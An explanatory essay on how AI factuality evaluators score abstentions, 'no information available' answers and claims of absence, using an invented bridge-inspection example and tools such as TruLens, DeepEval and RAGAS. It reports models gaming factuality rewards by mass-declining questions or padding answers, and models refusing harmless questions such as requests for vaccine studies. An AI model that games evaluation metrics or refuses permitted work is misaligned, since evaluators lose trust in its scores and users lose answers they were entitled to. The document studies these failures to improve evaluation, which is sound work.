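# How to score "no information available" answers, abstentions and unverifiable claims in AI evaluation

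## What a "no information available" answer can mean, and how automated checking works

Developers test language models on thousands of questions at a time, too many to mark by hand, so they usually grade the responses with software. The grader is most often another language model, called a judge, which is prompted to decide whether a response is true, or at least supported by some body of evidence. This is fairly simple when the response makes a definite claim. It is harder when the response is that no information is available, because the same words can make quite different claims, or none.

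Take an invented example. A user asks, "Did the Harlow Bridge fail any inspection before 2015?", and supplies a file of inspection reports. The bridge opened in 2010 and inspectors examined it once a year, so there were five inspections before 2015. A cover sheet in the file lists all five, and the bridge's owner records the results in these reports and nowhere else. Every report in the file records a pass. Consider four responses:

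- "I don't know."
- "The reports supplied mention no failure."
- "No failure is on record anywhere."
- "It failed in 2012."

"I don't know" is an abstention and asserts nothing about the bridge. "The reports supplied mention no failure" is a report on the sources, which anyone can check by reading the file. "No failure is on record anywhere" is a claim of absence about the world, and it could be false even if the file mentions no failure. "It failed in 2012" is an ordinary claim.

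The research literature often makes these distinctions more loosely. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but it also counts responses that reject the question's premise or set out several views without choosing one. Grouping these responses together may be harmless in a survey of how models behave, but it is a problem for scoring, because a response that rejects the premise makes a claim that evidence can contradict, while "I don't know" does not.

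Now suppose the model replies, "No information is available." This could be a report on the sources (the file contains nothing about a failure) or equally a claim of absence (no such information exists). A judge that has only the file will tend to check the first reading, because the file can settle it. It finds no mention of a failure and marks the sentence as supported. The user then sees "supported" beside a sentence they may well take to mean that the bridge never failed, which nobody has checked.

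In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check short biographies that commercial systems wrote about 183 individuals, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. One system wrote that there was "little information available about" Zamfir Arbore. The annotators marked the statement as not supported, and the error analysis attributed it to an irrelevant search result. An automated judge with few search results could easily have marked it as supported.

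### The same responses with two different files

An evaluator can mark a claim as supported if the evidence establishes it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, or unresolved for insufficient evidence if it does neither. The right verdict depends on which reports the user supplied. For example, a claim checked against a file with the cover sheet and the reports for 2010, 2011 and 2013 may get a different verdict when the file has the cover sheet and all five reports.

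| Response | Kind | Three of five reports | All five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Abstention | No verdict, since there is no claim to check | No verdict, though the file contains the answer |
| "The reports supplied mention no failure" | Report on the sources | Supported | Supported |
| "No failure is on record anywhere" | Claim of absence | Insufficient | Supported |
| "It failed in 2012" | Ordinary claim | Insufficient | Refuted |

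The report on the sources is supported in both columns, but the claim of absence is supported only when the file is complete. An evaluator that treats "no information is available" as a report on the sources will therefore look perfectly reliable on complete files, but will make mistakes on partial ones whenever the writer meant, or the reader understood, a claim of absence. Outside invented examples, most files are partial.

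A verdict also doesn't measure how useful an answer is. With three reports, "the reports supplied mention no failure" is true but leaves the user's question open. With five, "I don't know" omits an answer that was available to the model. Whoever designs the evaluator has to account for usefulness separately.

### How claim-by-claim checking works

The usual procedure splits the response into claims, retrieves evidence, has a judge give a verdict on each claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. Min and colleagues introduced it in this form for long answers, and most later tools change at least one step.

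A model first rewrites the response as a list of short statements, each with one piece of information, because a sentence is too coarse a unit to check. In the FActScore data, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that this method extracts too much, since long answers also contain advice, opinion and figures of speech. Their tool extracts only statements that describe an event or a state in the real world, and it uses the neighbouring sentences to identify what each pronoun refers to.

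Abstentions already cause a problem when responses are split into claims, because the splitter may return an empty list for "I don't know" or turn it into a claim about the model. FActScore avoids this by using rules to detect and remove abstentions, so its average covers only the prompts a model responded to.

Retrieval differs more from tool to tool. FActScore looks up passages in Wikipedia. VeriScore searches Google for each claim and keeps up to ten results. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which audits encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory, searches only for the subject's name, so that an article's wording cannot influence the evidence it is checked against. None of these methods works very well for claims of absence. A search can look for a particular passage that supports "it failed in 2012", but there is no such passage to look for when the claim is "no failure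 is on record anywhere", and ten results that mention no failure are only weak evidence that no other source records one.

Next, the judge receives a claim and the evidence and returns a verdict. In the automated version of FActScore, the prompt contains little more than the retrieved passages, the claim and the words "True or False?". Newer systems give the judge more information. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds the original question and a reference answer, and has the judge choose between supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Only "supported" counts in the response's favour.

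The simplest way to combine the verdicts is precision, P = S/T, where S is the number of claims the evidence supports and T is the total number of claims. Precision rewards brevity, since a response with only one claim scores 100% if that claim is supported. VeriScore therefore adds a recall term, R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. It sets K to the median number of claims per response in the domain and reports the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR/(P + R).

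When "No information is available about any failed inspection" goes through these steps with the three-report file, the splitter returns one claim. Retrieval returns the three reports, all of which record passes. The judge finds nothing in them that conflicts with the sentence and marks it supported. Precision is therefore 1/1, and several evaluation tools give non-answers full marks in much the same way. With the recall term and K set at 20, the same response gets R = 0.05 and a combined score just under 0.10. This large difference comes entirely from the formula, and nobody has established whether the response is true.

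*ElementCheck* (2026) describes two shortcuts that designers use to reduce cost. VeriFastScore uses a trained model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact uses the model's confidence to settle some claims before any search. Relying on confidence is reasonable for well-known facts, but it looks much riskier for a claim of absence, where most of the evidence comes from the search.

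### Three verdicts, and why tools often keep two

The three-way scheme is older than language-model judges. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presented 185,445 claims that annotators had labelled against Wikipedia as supported, refuted or "not enough info". The annotators had to judge whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. "Not enough info" was for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle.

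*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its labels with a toy example. The supplied text describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is supported, and "Bananas are green" is contradictory. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported because the text doesn't mention prices. "Enjoy your fruit!" gets a fourth label, for sentences that need no evidence (greetings, questions, opinions and disclaimers). A response passes if every claim in it is supported or needs no evidence, so a response made up entirely of disclaimers passes.

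Claims with several parts need a stricter rule. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, and as contradicted if the evidence contradicts at least one part. A claim is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or has evidence on both sides. When people applied these definitions to 320 claims, they found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and 9 contradicted. Because so few were contradicted, the tool merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category.

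Merging "refuted" and "insufficient" into "unsupported" hides whether the evidence contradicts a claim or just doesn't settle it. In the bridge example, "It failed in 2012" would be "unsupported" with three reports, when it may be true, and also with five, when the 2012 report shows it to be false. Saeed and Razniewski keep the verdicts separate for this reason. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, they found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. A two-verdict scheme would label nearly a third of these claims unsupported, which many readers would take to mean false. Leaving out the insufficient claims would put precision for the same articles at roughly 98%.

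### Support in the file and truth in the world

Whether a response is "supported" depends on what it is checked against. Groundedness, also called faithfulness, is the degree to which the material supplied to the model supports its response, while factuality is whether the response is true in the world. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes the two by the reference used to check the output, and notes that text can be faithful to its source and still be false, for instance because the source is out of date.

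The bridge example shows how groundedness and truth can differ. Suppose an inspector wrote "pass" in 2012 by mistake. Then "it passed in 2012" is grounded in the full file but false. With the three-report file, "it failed in 2012" might be true, but it would be an ungrounded lucky guess. For a report on the sources, groundedness and truth are the same, because the supplied material determines whether the report is true. This makes such reports easy to verify. The truth of a claim of absence, however, depends on records that may lie outside the file, so a judge built to measure groundedness is poorly suited to checking it.

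A model can be good at staying within a supplied document (grounding) but poor at answering factual questions from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding, with 69.9%, but scored only 30.7% from memory. Gemini 3 Pro came first from memory, with 76.4%, and fourth on grounding. A buyer could learn little from a single "factuality" score about which of the two a model does well.

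In practice, many "factuality" scores are groundedness scores computed against a larger source. Min and colleagues say openly that their metric measures whether a chosen knowledge source supports a claim, and they decline to treat truth as a single global standard. It seems right to read any such score this way, so a claim that fails a check against Wikipedia is unsupported by Wikipedia but not necessarily false.

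### Reading a missing fact

When the evidence never mentions something, whether it supports, refutes or leaves open a claim about that thing depends on how one interprets the omission. Database researchers distinguish two basic interpretations. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, explain them with a small collection of facts about Marie Curie in which Poland is her only listed citizenship. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the collection is false, so Curie was not an Australian citizen. The open-world assumption treats missing facts as unknown, so she may or may not have been one.

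Neither reading works for every case. Under the open-world reading, a collection that records only positive facts can never support the answer "no". The closed-world reading leads to "no" far too often. For example, the answer to whether Curie was a French citizen would be "no", although she was one.

Evaluators switch between these two readings, sometimes without saying so. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators not to treat missing information as evidence that a claim is false. Given a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, annotators were to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info", because people can hold two citizenships. The FActScore annotators sometimes did the opposite. A biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it, and the error analysis counted this as a contradiction,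 on the reasoning that the pages would have mentioned the role if it were real. That reasoning is sensible enough for a film credit, but the same analysis found that annotators had wrongly rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the publication *Românul*, which was missing from his own page but mentioned on the page about *Românul*.

The middle way is to treat the evidence as closed only where there is reason to think it complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe two kinds of statement that can provide such a reason. A completeness assertion states that a collection contains every fact of a given kind. A cardinality assertion gives the number of such facts in the world, which can be compared with the number in the collection. The cover sheet in the Harlow file serves as a cardinality assertion. It lists five inspections, so a file with three reports has 60% of them, and a file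 with five has them all.

Whether evidence is complete depends on the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states that a lack of evidence of something justifies answering "no" only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the scope of the question. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". For example, a complete set of reports from 2012 to 2014 cannot show that the bridge never failed before 2015, because it leaves out 2010 and 2011. In tests, models often misjudge whether this condition is met.

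### What people do with the scores

Misreading a "no information available" answer matters because companies use scores of this kind to choose between products, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. The treatment of empty responses can change a ranking. Jacovi and colleagues noticed that short, evasive answers could score well on groundedness, so they disqualified any response that all three of their judges considered a failure to address the request. Final scores fell by 1% to 5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from first place to second.

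Scoring flaws matter more in training, where the score becomes a reward and the model tends towards whatever raises it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that one reward increased both precision and detail because the model added correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 36.9% of the time. Adding a relevance term to the reward raised that figure to 54.4%.

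Abstentions can be exploited in the same way. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published training methods. One of them, KnowRL, has a correctness reward that gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. When they left out KnowRL's preliminary training stage, or used the learning rate in the released code, the model collapsed into refusing. The model that KnowRL's developers released did not collapse in this way, and it scored higher than its base model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Amatya and colleagues found that it declined most of the questions, and that its score rose because the metric excludes refusals.

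## Why evaluation tools mark non-answers as supported

KnowRL's released model gained from a metric that left out refusals. Other tools include non-answers in the score and give them full marks, for several unrelated reasons. Some developers wrote this rule into the judge's prompt. In other tools, it follows from the definition of a true claim, the choice of evidence, or a division by zero. A tool with none of these faults can still mark non-answers as supported if its judge is lenient.

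Most of the tools below test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the user's question.

### A prompt that gives abstentions the top score

TruLens, an open-source evaluation library from the TruEra team, grades a RAG system on three scales from 0 to 3. Context relevance measures whether the retrieved passages bear on the question, groundedness measures whether the passages support the response, and answer relevance measures whether the response addresses the question. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* prints the prompts in full.

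To measure groundedness, TruLens splits the response into claims, uses a model to discard trivial ones with no factual content, and sends each remaining claim to a judge together with all the retrieved passages. Under the judge's criteria, claims that the source directly supports score high and other claims score low, except that statements of doubt, including "admissions of uncertainty or not knowing the answer", count as abstentions and get the maximum score of 3. In a template, the judge also writes NOTHING FOUND if no passage matches the claim and ABSTENTION if the claim is an abstention. So when the passages contain nothing relevant, a claim can get the lowest or the highest score depending on which of these labels the judge chooses.

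That choice is easy for "I don't know" but much harder for "No information is available about any failed inspection", which could be an admission of not knowing or a statement about the world. The criteria don't explain how to tell these apart, and they don't require the judge to confirm that the model had no relevant information. As worded, the rule would give "I could not find a failed inspection in these reports" a 3 even if one of the reports recorded a failure.

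The same response scores 0 on answer relevance, because the criteria assign 0 to "I don't know" and to refusals. The 3 for groundedness and the 0 for relevance are consistent, since the response added nothing unsupported but didn't answer the question. Groundedness can mislead when someone looks at it alone, or averages it over a test set and treats the result as a measure of accuracy. A system that declined every question would average 3 out of 3 on groundedness, unless the filter for trivial claims had removed its responses.

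Snowflake compared these judges with human labels, using GPT-4o as the judge model. On 11,000 examples from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 claim-verification datasets, the groundedness judge had a precision of 78%, so roughly 22% of the claims it accepted were labeled as not grounded. The answer-relevance test used correct answers as positive examples and answers to other questions as negative ones. It included no refusals, so it didn't measure how reliably the judge applies the rule that refusals score 0.

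TruLens' current *Feedback Template Reference* lists a second groundedness measure alongside the ordinary one. The second measure uses one template to detect abstentions and another to classify whether the source can answer the question, so "I don't know" can be treated differently when the source contained the answer. TruLens' reference pages describe each template's purpose but don't include its prompt, so users have to check the prompt in their installed version to see whether abstentions still get the maximum score.

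### Counting a claim as true unless the evidence contradicts it

DeepEval, another open-source library, produces a similar result because of how it defines a truthful claim. According to its *Faithfulness* documentation, the score is the number of truthful claims divided by the total number of claims, and a claim is truthful if it does not contradict any fact in the retrieved passages. A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict therefore counts the same as a supported one.

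The default score is (T − R)/T, where T is the total number of claims and R is the number refuted. Turning on the `penalize_ambiguous_claims` setting, which is off by default, changes the score to (T − R − I)/T, where I is the number of claims with insufficient evidence.

In the user post *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, eyanpen describes asking a RAG system how a 5G core network sets up a data session. The system gave a detailed technical answer, but its search had found only tables of contents from the relevant standards. The judge extracted 20 claims and returned "idk" for every one, because section headings can neither confirm nor contradict them. The default score was (20 − 0)/20 = 1.00, and the tool generated an explanation that the output "fully aligns with the retrieval context". With the penalty switched on, the same 20 verdicts give (20 − 0 − 20)/20 = 0.00.

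That response was a full answer, but the arithmetic is the same for a non-answer. Suppose the Harlow Bridge file contains three of the five reports. "No failure is on record anywhere" scores 1/1 because nothing in the file contradicts it. "It failed in 2012" scores 1/1 for the same reason, even though the two statements can't both be true.

The penalty gives both statements 0, which is correct in that the file supports neither, but it may also give 0 to an accurate report on the sources. eyanpen describes a second case in which the passages did support a summary sentence, but the judge returned "idk" because no passage stated the point outright. A judge could make the same mistake with "The reports supplied mention no failure", since inspection reports don't normally contain sentences about what they leave out and the judge has to infer it from the whole file.

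DeepEval's documentation contradicts its default definition in the FAQ on the same page, which says that a true claim counts as unfaithful if it is missing from the retrieved text. The tool also has a mode in which a specialised model called Jev grades the whole response on three questions: whether the passages support every factual claim (weight 2), whether no claim contradicts them (weight 1), and how much of the response is grounded (weight 1). If Jev judged eyanpen's 20 claims perfectly and with full confidence, the score would be (2×0 + 1×1 + 1×0)/4 = 0.25. Depending on the settings, the same response could therefore score 1.00, 0.25 or 0.00 under the same metric name.

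A few tools apply the non-contradiction rule under the name "groundedness", which most readers would take to mean support. Judgment Labs' groundedness scorer, for example, returns 1 if the response follows the task instructions and doesn't contradict the retrieved material. If the instructions require the model to say so when it can't find an answer, "No information is available" scores 1 unless the retrieved material contradicts it.

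Accepting any statement that the sources don't contradict is a reasonable rule, because retrieved text is usually partial and a good answer may include background that it omits. A tool that rejected everything unmentioned would raise many false alarms. The rule is the right test for catching statements that conflict with the sources, but it can't establish that a statement is true.

### Checking a response against the passages it came from

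TruLens and DeepEval both give the judge the passages that the system retrieved for the model. This works well for an ordinary claim. If a response states that the bridge passed in 2013, the judge can look for the 2013 report. For a non-answer, though, the check is circular:

1. The search misses a relevant record.
2. The model reads the remaining passages, finds nothing, and replies that no information is available.
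3. The judge reads the same passages, finds nothing, and marks the reply as supported.

The judge sees the same search results as the model, so it cannot detect a record that the search missed. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about whether particular bridges ever failed an inspection. For 70 of them no failure is on record, and for the other 30 a failure is on record but the search missed it. The model replies "No failure is on record" every time, and the judge marks all 100 replies as supported. The groundedness score is 100%, although 30 of the replies are false.

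Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. The odds that a claim is true, once the judge has marked it as supported, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(supported | claim true) / P(supported | claim false).

When the judge sees only the passages that the model saw, it is about as likely to return "supported" when the search missed a record as when no record exists. The ratio of these two likelihoods is close to 1, so after the evaluation the probability that the claim is true is still 70%. A stronger judge or a panel of judges doesn't help if it reads the same passages.

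Scoring retrieval separately helps somewhat. DeepEval's documentation refers users to separate metrics for it, and TruLens has a context relevance score. If a response scores 3 for groundedness while its passages score 0 for context relevance, the search has probably gone wrong. But relevant passages can still be incomplete. Three of the five Harlow reports deserve high relevance scores for a question about failed inspections, yet they leave two years uncovered. The context-relevance judge also marks too many passages as relevant. When Snowflake tested it on search results that people had graded, only 51% of the passages it marked relevant were relevant by the human labels.

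Circular checking can occur without a language model as judge. *Eywa* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI agents, describes a scorer in its test code for LoCoMo, a benchmark that tests memory of conversations. The scorer, written in the style of the official one, can credit a refusal when the retrieved text doesn't contain the correct answer word for word. This is useful for adversarial questions, where refusing is the right response, but on an ordinary question it can reward the system for a failed search or for not recognising an answer in different words. If the correct answer is "her sister" and the retrieved passage has "my sibling Anna", a refusal could earn credit.

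The paper therefore defines a refusal-aware F1. Standard F1 measures the word overlap between a response and the correct answer. The refusal-aware version scores real answers the same way but gives 0 to any refusal to answer a question that has an answer. Eywa uses it as a diagnostic, not as its main score.

Avoiding this circularity requires either evidence the model didn't have, such as the results of an independent search, or proof that the supplied file is complete, such as the cover sheet in the Harlow file. Asking the judge whether the evidence is complete may not be enough, because language models often get that question wrong.

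### Responses with no claims to divide by

When a tool splits "I don't know" into claims and finds none, precision becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Developers have to choose what score to assign instead, and their choices vary widely.

RAGAS is an open-source library whose faithfulness score is the share of a response's statements that the retrieved passages support. Its prompt for extracting statements includes an example in which the answer "Sorry, I can't provide answer to that question" produces an empty list of statements. *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness* (aldrinjenson, 2024), a bug report about version 0.1.3, noted that the tool sometimes returned NaN, the symbol for an undefined number, when the documents didn't cover the question. A maintainer replied that this was deliberate, because a response like "sorry not possible" isn't unfaithful and so shouldn't get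 a score.

That is a reasonable position, but NaN doesn't reliably identify non-answers. Several people in the thread also got it for ordinary answers whose passages did contain the information. The maintainers mainly blamed judge models that failed to produce valid JSON, the structured format that the tool reads. One user logged the calls and found that the judge had extracted the right statement, then kept inventing new questions and answers until it ran out of space. Anyone who drops NaN values from an average may therefore be dropping refusals, formatting failures or both. A refusal doesn't always produce an empty list, either. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that RAGAS 0.4.3 counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

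*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a fast checker, instead sets the combined score to 0 whenever the evidence supports none of the claims, including when a response makes no claims. FActScore removes abstentions before averaging, while a response made up of disclaimers passes the support check in FACTS Grounding.

The choice matters when, for example, a model answers four of ten questions with an average precision of 0.80 and declines the other six.

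| Treatment of a response with no claims | Tool that does this | Average for the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | FActScore | 0.80 |
| Return NaN | RAGAS 0.1.3 | 0.80 if the average skips NaN, otherwise undefined |
| Count it as a pass | FACTS Grounding's support check | 0.92 |
| Count it as 0 | VeriFastScore | 0.32 |

Counting a refusal as a pass ranks this model above one that answers all ten questions at 0.80, which rewards declining to answer. Counting it as 0 scores "I don't know" the same as a response in which every claim is unsupported. Leaving refusals out seems the most defensible choice for a score that measures precision, but only if the developers publish the answer rate beside it. Otherwise, readers can't tell that the 0.80 comes from four questions.

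Citation checks can have the same gap. One check in the TruLens documentation tests whether each numbered citation points to a passage that supports the claim, and it deliberately ignores claims with no citation. A non-answer usually cites nothing, so the check has nothing to mark as unsupported.

Evaluation tools can avoid this problem by detecting non-answers before computing any scores. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn RAG conversations, first uses a separate judge to identify "I don't know" responses, with over 97% accuracy. The paper explains that its other metrics "were not designed to measure" such responses correctly. Instead of applying the faithfulness formula, the benchmark gives an "I don't know" a score of 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable or partly answerable. This method requires someone to label every question as answerable or not.

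### Wording and lenient judges

Phrasing also affects the scores some tools give. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic metrics that score how consistent a summary is with its source. They found that "the document" and "document discusses" were among the two-word phrases that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries. They then scored the fragment "the document discusses" as if it were a whole summary, and did the same with a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document. They also added each of these to the end of real summaries.

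Four of the metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) scored the empty phrases alone over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding the phrases to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when one of the phrases followed it. These four metrics use relatively small models trained for the task. The phrases barely affected the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to act as a judge.

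Many non-answers use very similar words ("the documents do not discuss any failed inspection"), so they may get some of the same undeserved credit. However, Ramprasad and Wallace didn't test non-answers, and they also found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with extra negations, even when the meaning stayed the same. A typical non-answer both mentions the documents and contains a negation, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

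Padding is a more predictable problem. When the experimenters added random sentences from the source to a faulty summary, most of the metrics rose, often by as much as when someone fixed the errors. Claim-by-claim precision has this weakness because it gives every claim equal weight. If a model replies that no failure is on record anywhere and then adds nine correct facts about the bridge, its precision is at least 9/10, even if the judge rejects the statement that answers the question.

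Empty phrases mislead prompted judges less, but these judges sometimes rely on their training data instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini source documents that contradicted well-known facts. It rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the documents were accurate, it rated the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. A judge that relies on its training data might accept "no failure is on record" for an obscure bridge because that data mentions no failure, which is weak evidence when the bridge is rarely written about.

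The closest thing to a measurement of how language-model judges treat refusals comes from work on personalisation. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) had models predict how the writers of 14 autobiographies would respond to situations taken from passages the models had not seen. A panel of five language models compared each prediction with the real passage and scored it from 1 to 5, with 1 for a refusal or an off-base response. Gulaya then searched the responses about the writers the models knew least for phrases typical of refusals, and found 192 refusals.

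Refusals should all have scored 1, but 82.8% had an average between 1.0 and 1.5, while 9.4% scored 2 or more and 3.1% scored 3 or more. The extra credit varied with the model that wrote the refusal. In a larger audit, 14.3% of refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 2, compared with 26.3% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to describe some plausible behaviour before declining to predict.

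The follow-up analysis in Gulaya's paper gives little support to its suggestion that judges are most generous when a refusal recites related facts. Refusals by models that had retrieved material scored 0.21 to 0.23 points higher than refusals by models with no material, but quoting the retrieved text made almost no difference (0.027 points, p = 0.67). The judges didn't know which responses came with retrieval, so the style or length of those refusals more likely explains the higher scores. Length does seem to matter when models have no material, since longer responses then scored higher (a correlation of 0.60).

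These judges were scoring predictions, and no human graded the same responses, so the percentages don't transfer directly to groundedness. They do show that some judges give refusals more than the lowest mark even when the rubric explicitly requires it. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how often judges mark "no information" statements as supported.

For ordinary claims, there is some evidence that errors favour the response. The VeriFastScore paper reports that its first author checked 401 of the tool's claims by hand and estimated that 8.5% had the wrong verdict. In 76% of those errors (about 26 of 34), the tool had marked an unsupported claim as supported. Only unsupported claims can be wrongly accepted, so these 26 errors should be compared with the number of unsupported claims, not with all 401. In the test data that the sample came from, 41% of claims were labelled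 unsupported. If the sample had the same mix, it contained around 164 such claims, and the tool wrongly accepted roughly one in six.

According to Rajendhran and colleagues, these mistakes often happened when the evidence matched only part of a claim or only shared its topic, for instance when it concerned a similar entity at a different time. This pattern is worrying for claims of absence, because a search for "no inspection failure is on record" returns passages about the right bridge, its inspections and its safety record, which share the claim's topic without establishing it. However, only one person checked the small sample, and the error rate for claims of absence could be quite different.

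### Where the lenient rule is justified

The argument for leniency is that these metrics are meant to catch hallucinations, and a non-answer such as "I don't know" contains no invented claims. Penalising it as a hallucination would favour models that guess. The RAGAS maintainer made essentially this argument when he declined to call such an answer unfaithful.

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021, was an early benchmark to adopt the principle. Its 817 questions cover subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" to every question. The benchmark therefore scored informativeness separately, counting "I have no comment" as uninformative, and reported how many answers were both truthful and informative.

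The argument works well for "I don't know", and also for "the reports supplied mention no failure" if the reports do not in fact mention one. Someone has to check the reports to establish that, and a rule that gives the maximum score to every admission of not knowing doesn't include this check.

This leniency doesn't work for a claim like "no failure is on record anywhere", which can be as false as an invented date. A false claim of absence could also do more damage, because a reader who believes it has no reason to keep looking. TruthfulQA's leniency didn't cover such claims, because its graders had reference answers and would count them as untruthful if they were false. A groundedness judge has only the retrieved passages to check them against.

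Developers who keep the lenient rule for abstentions need a second score for usefulness, and several have added one. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests when models refuse, uses a combined measure on one of its two datasets. A response to an answerable question scores 1 only if it passes an eligibility check and every claim is supported only by passages already identified as relevant. The eligibility check serves the same purpose as informativeness in TruthfulQA and answer relevance in TruLens, so an accurate but empty response can't get full marks.

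A usefulness score doesn't help detect a false claim of absence, though. "No failure is on record anywhere" answers the user's question directly, so it deserves a high mark for relevance, and Snowflake points out that even an incorrect answer can score as perfectly relevant. If the groundedness judge mistakes the sentence for an admission of not knowing, it also gets a 3, the maximum, for groundedness. The false claim could therefore get top marks on both scores, while "I don't know" would lose marks on relevance and an invented date would lose marks on groundedness.

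## Sorting responses into answers, abstentions and claims of absence

An evaluator can decide what kind of statement a response makes before scoring it, so that a claim of absence is not mistaken for an admission of not knowing. Many responses contain more than one kind of statement, so it is better to sort each part separately. If the user asked three things, the evaluator should sort the reply to each.

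### Four questions, in order

For each part of a response, the evaluator (a person or a prompted judge) asks:

1. Does it commit to an answer? It does if a reader who trusted it would stop asking. "It failed in 2012" is an ordinary claim. "It never failed" and "No failure is on record anywhere" also answer the question, and they are claims of absence.
2. Does it assert anything else about the world? "The bridge opened in 2010" doesn't say whether the bridge failed, but it could be false, so it needs checking like any other claim. It earns no credit as an answer.
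3. Does it only describe the sources? "The reports supplied mention no failure" is a report on the sources.
4. Does it decline on safety or policy grounds? "I can't discuss the safety of public infrastructure" is a safety refusal and belongs in a separate count.

Anything left over, such as "I don't know", is an abstention.

The order in which an evaluator checks for each category matters because one reply can fit several. "I can't give safety advice, but that bridge has never failed" is both a refusal and a claim of absence. An evaluator that looked for refusals first would classify it as a refusal and never check the claim. Looking for claims first adds little work, since a plain refusal contains none.

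| Reply about the Harlow Bridge | How to sort it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not certain, but I think it failed in 2012" | Ordinary claim, despite the hedge |
| "It passed in 2010, 2011 and 2013. I can't say about the other years" | Three ordinary claims and an abstention |
| "I can't tell. Inspectors examined it every year" | Abstention, plus a claim to check that earns no credit as an answer |
| "I found no failure in the reports, so there was none" | Report on the sources, then a claim of absence |
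| "No information is available" | Report on the sources if the context limits it to the file, otherwise a claim of absence |

Safety refusals need their own count because a model that declines many harmless questions would otherwise look unusually careful about its facts. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models 1,000 prompts drawn from real conversations and used GPT-4 Turbo to sort the refusals into eight types, including safety concerns, requests for clarification and lack of knowledge. A manual review of Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals found that 25% gave an invalid reason. One user had asked for studies on the recommended interval between COVID vaccines, and the model declined, treating this as a request for medical advice. Perceived misinformation risks accounted for 49% of the unnecessary refusals. A single "declined to answer" category would have credited all of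 these refusals as caution. Gemini 1.5 Pro is long out of date, so the 25% is weak evidence about current models.

### Hedges, partial answers and recited facts

Published evaluations sort the hard cases differently, and sometimes one evaluation sorts the same sentence in two ways. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call a search tool. They used one grader for questions with a known answer and another for questions without one.

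The first grader's instructions include worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that gives both names and adds "but I'm not sure" is correct. A reply that gives only one name is incorrect, and so is "Barack Obama does not have any children", which is a false claim of absence. A reply that declines to answer without a web search but mentions that Obama has two children counts as not attempted, because it omits the names and doesn't contradict them. These rulings are sensible, but they depend on having the right answer to compare with.

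The second grader only decides whether a reply is an abstention, and a reply with enough caveats can qualify. The first grader would count "Probably 2012, but I'm not sure" as an answer, while the second could count it as an abstention. A model that added "but I'm not sure" to every guess might get credit on both halves of the test. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* prevents this with a rule that a hedge does not cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as a claim about X.

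Xie and colleagues adapted their second grader from the one in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions. Its definition of abstention includes detailed replies that answer only some aspects of a question, whereas in the Obama example half an answer counted as wrong. If each response gets only one label, calling a partial answer an abstention leaves its claims unchecked, while calling it an answer hides the part the model declined to answer.

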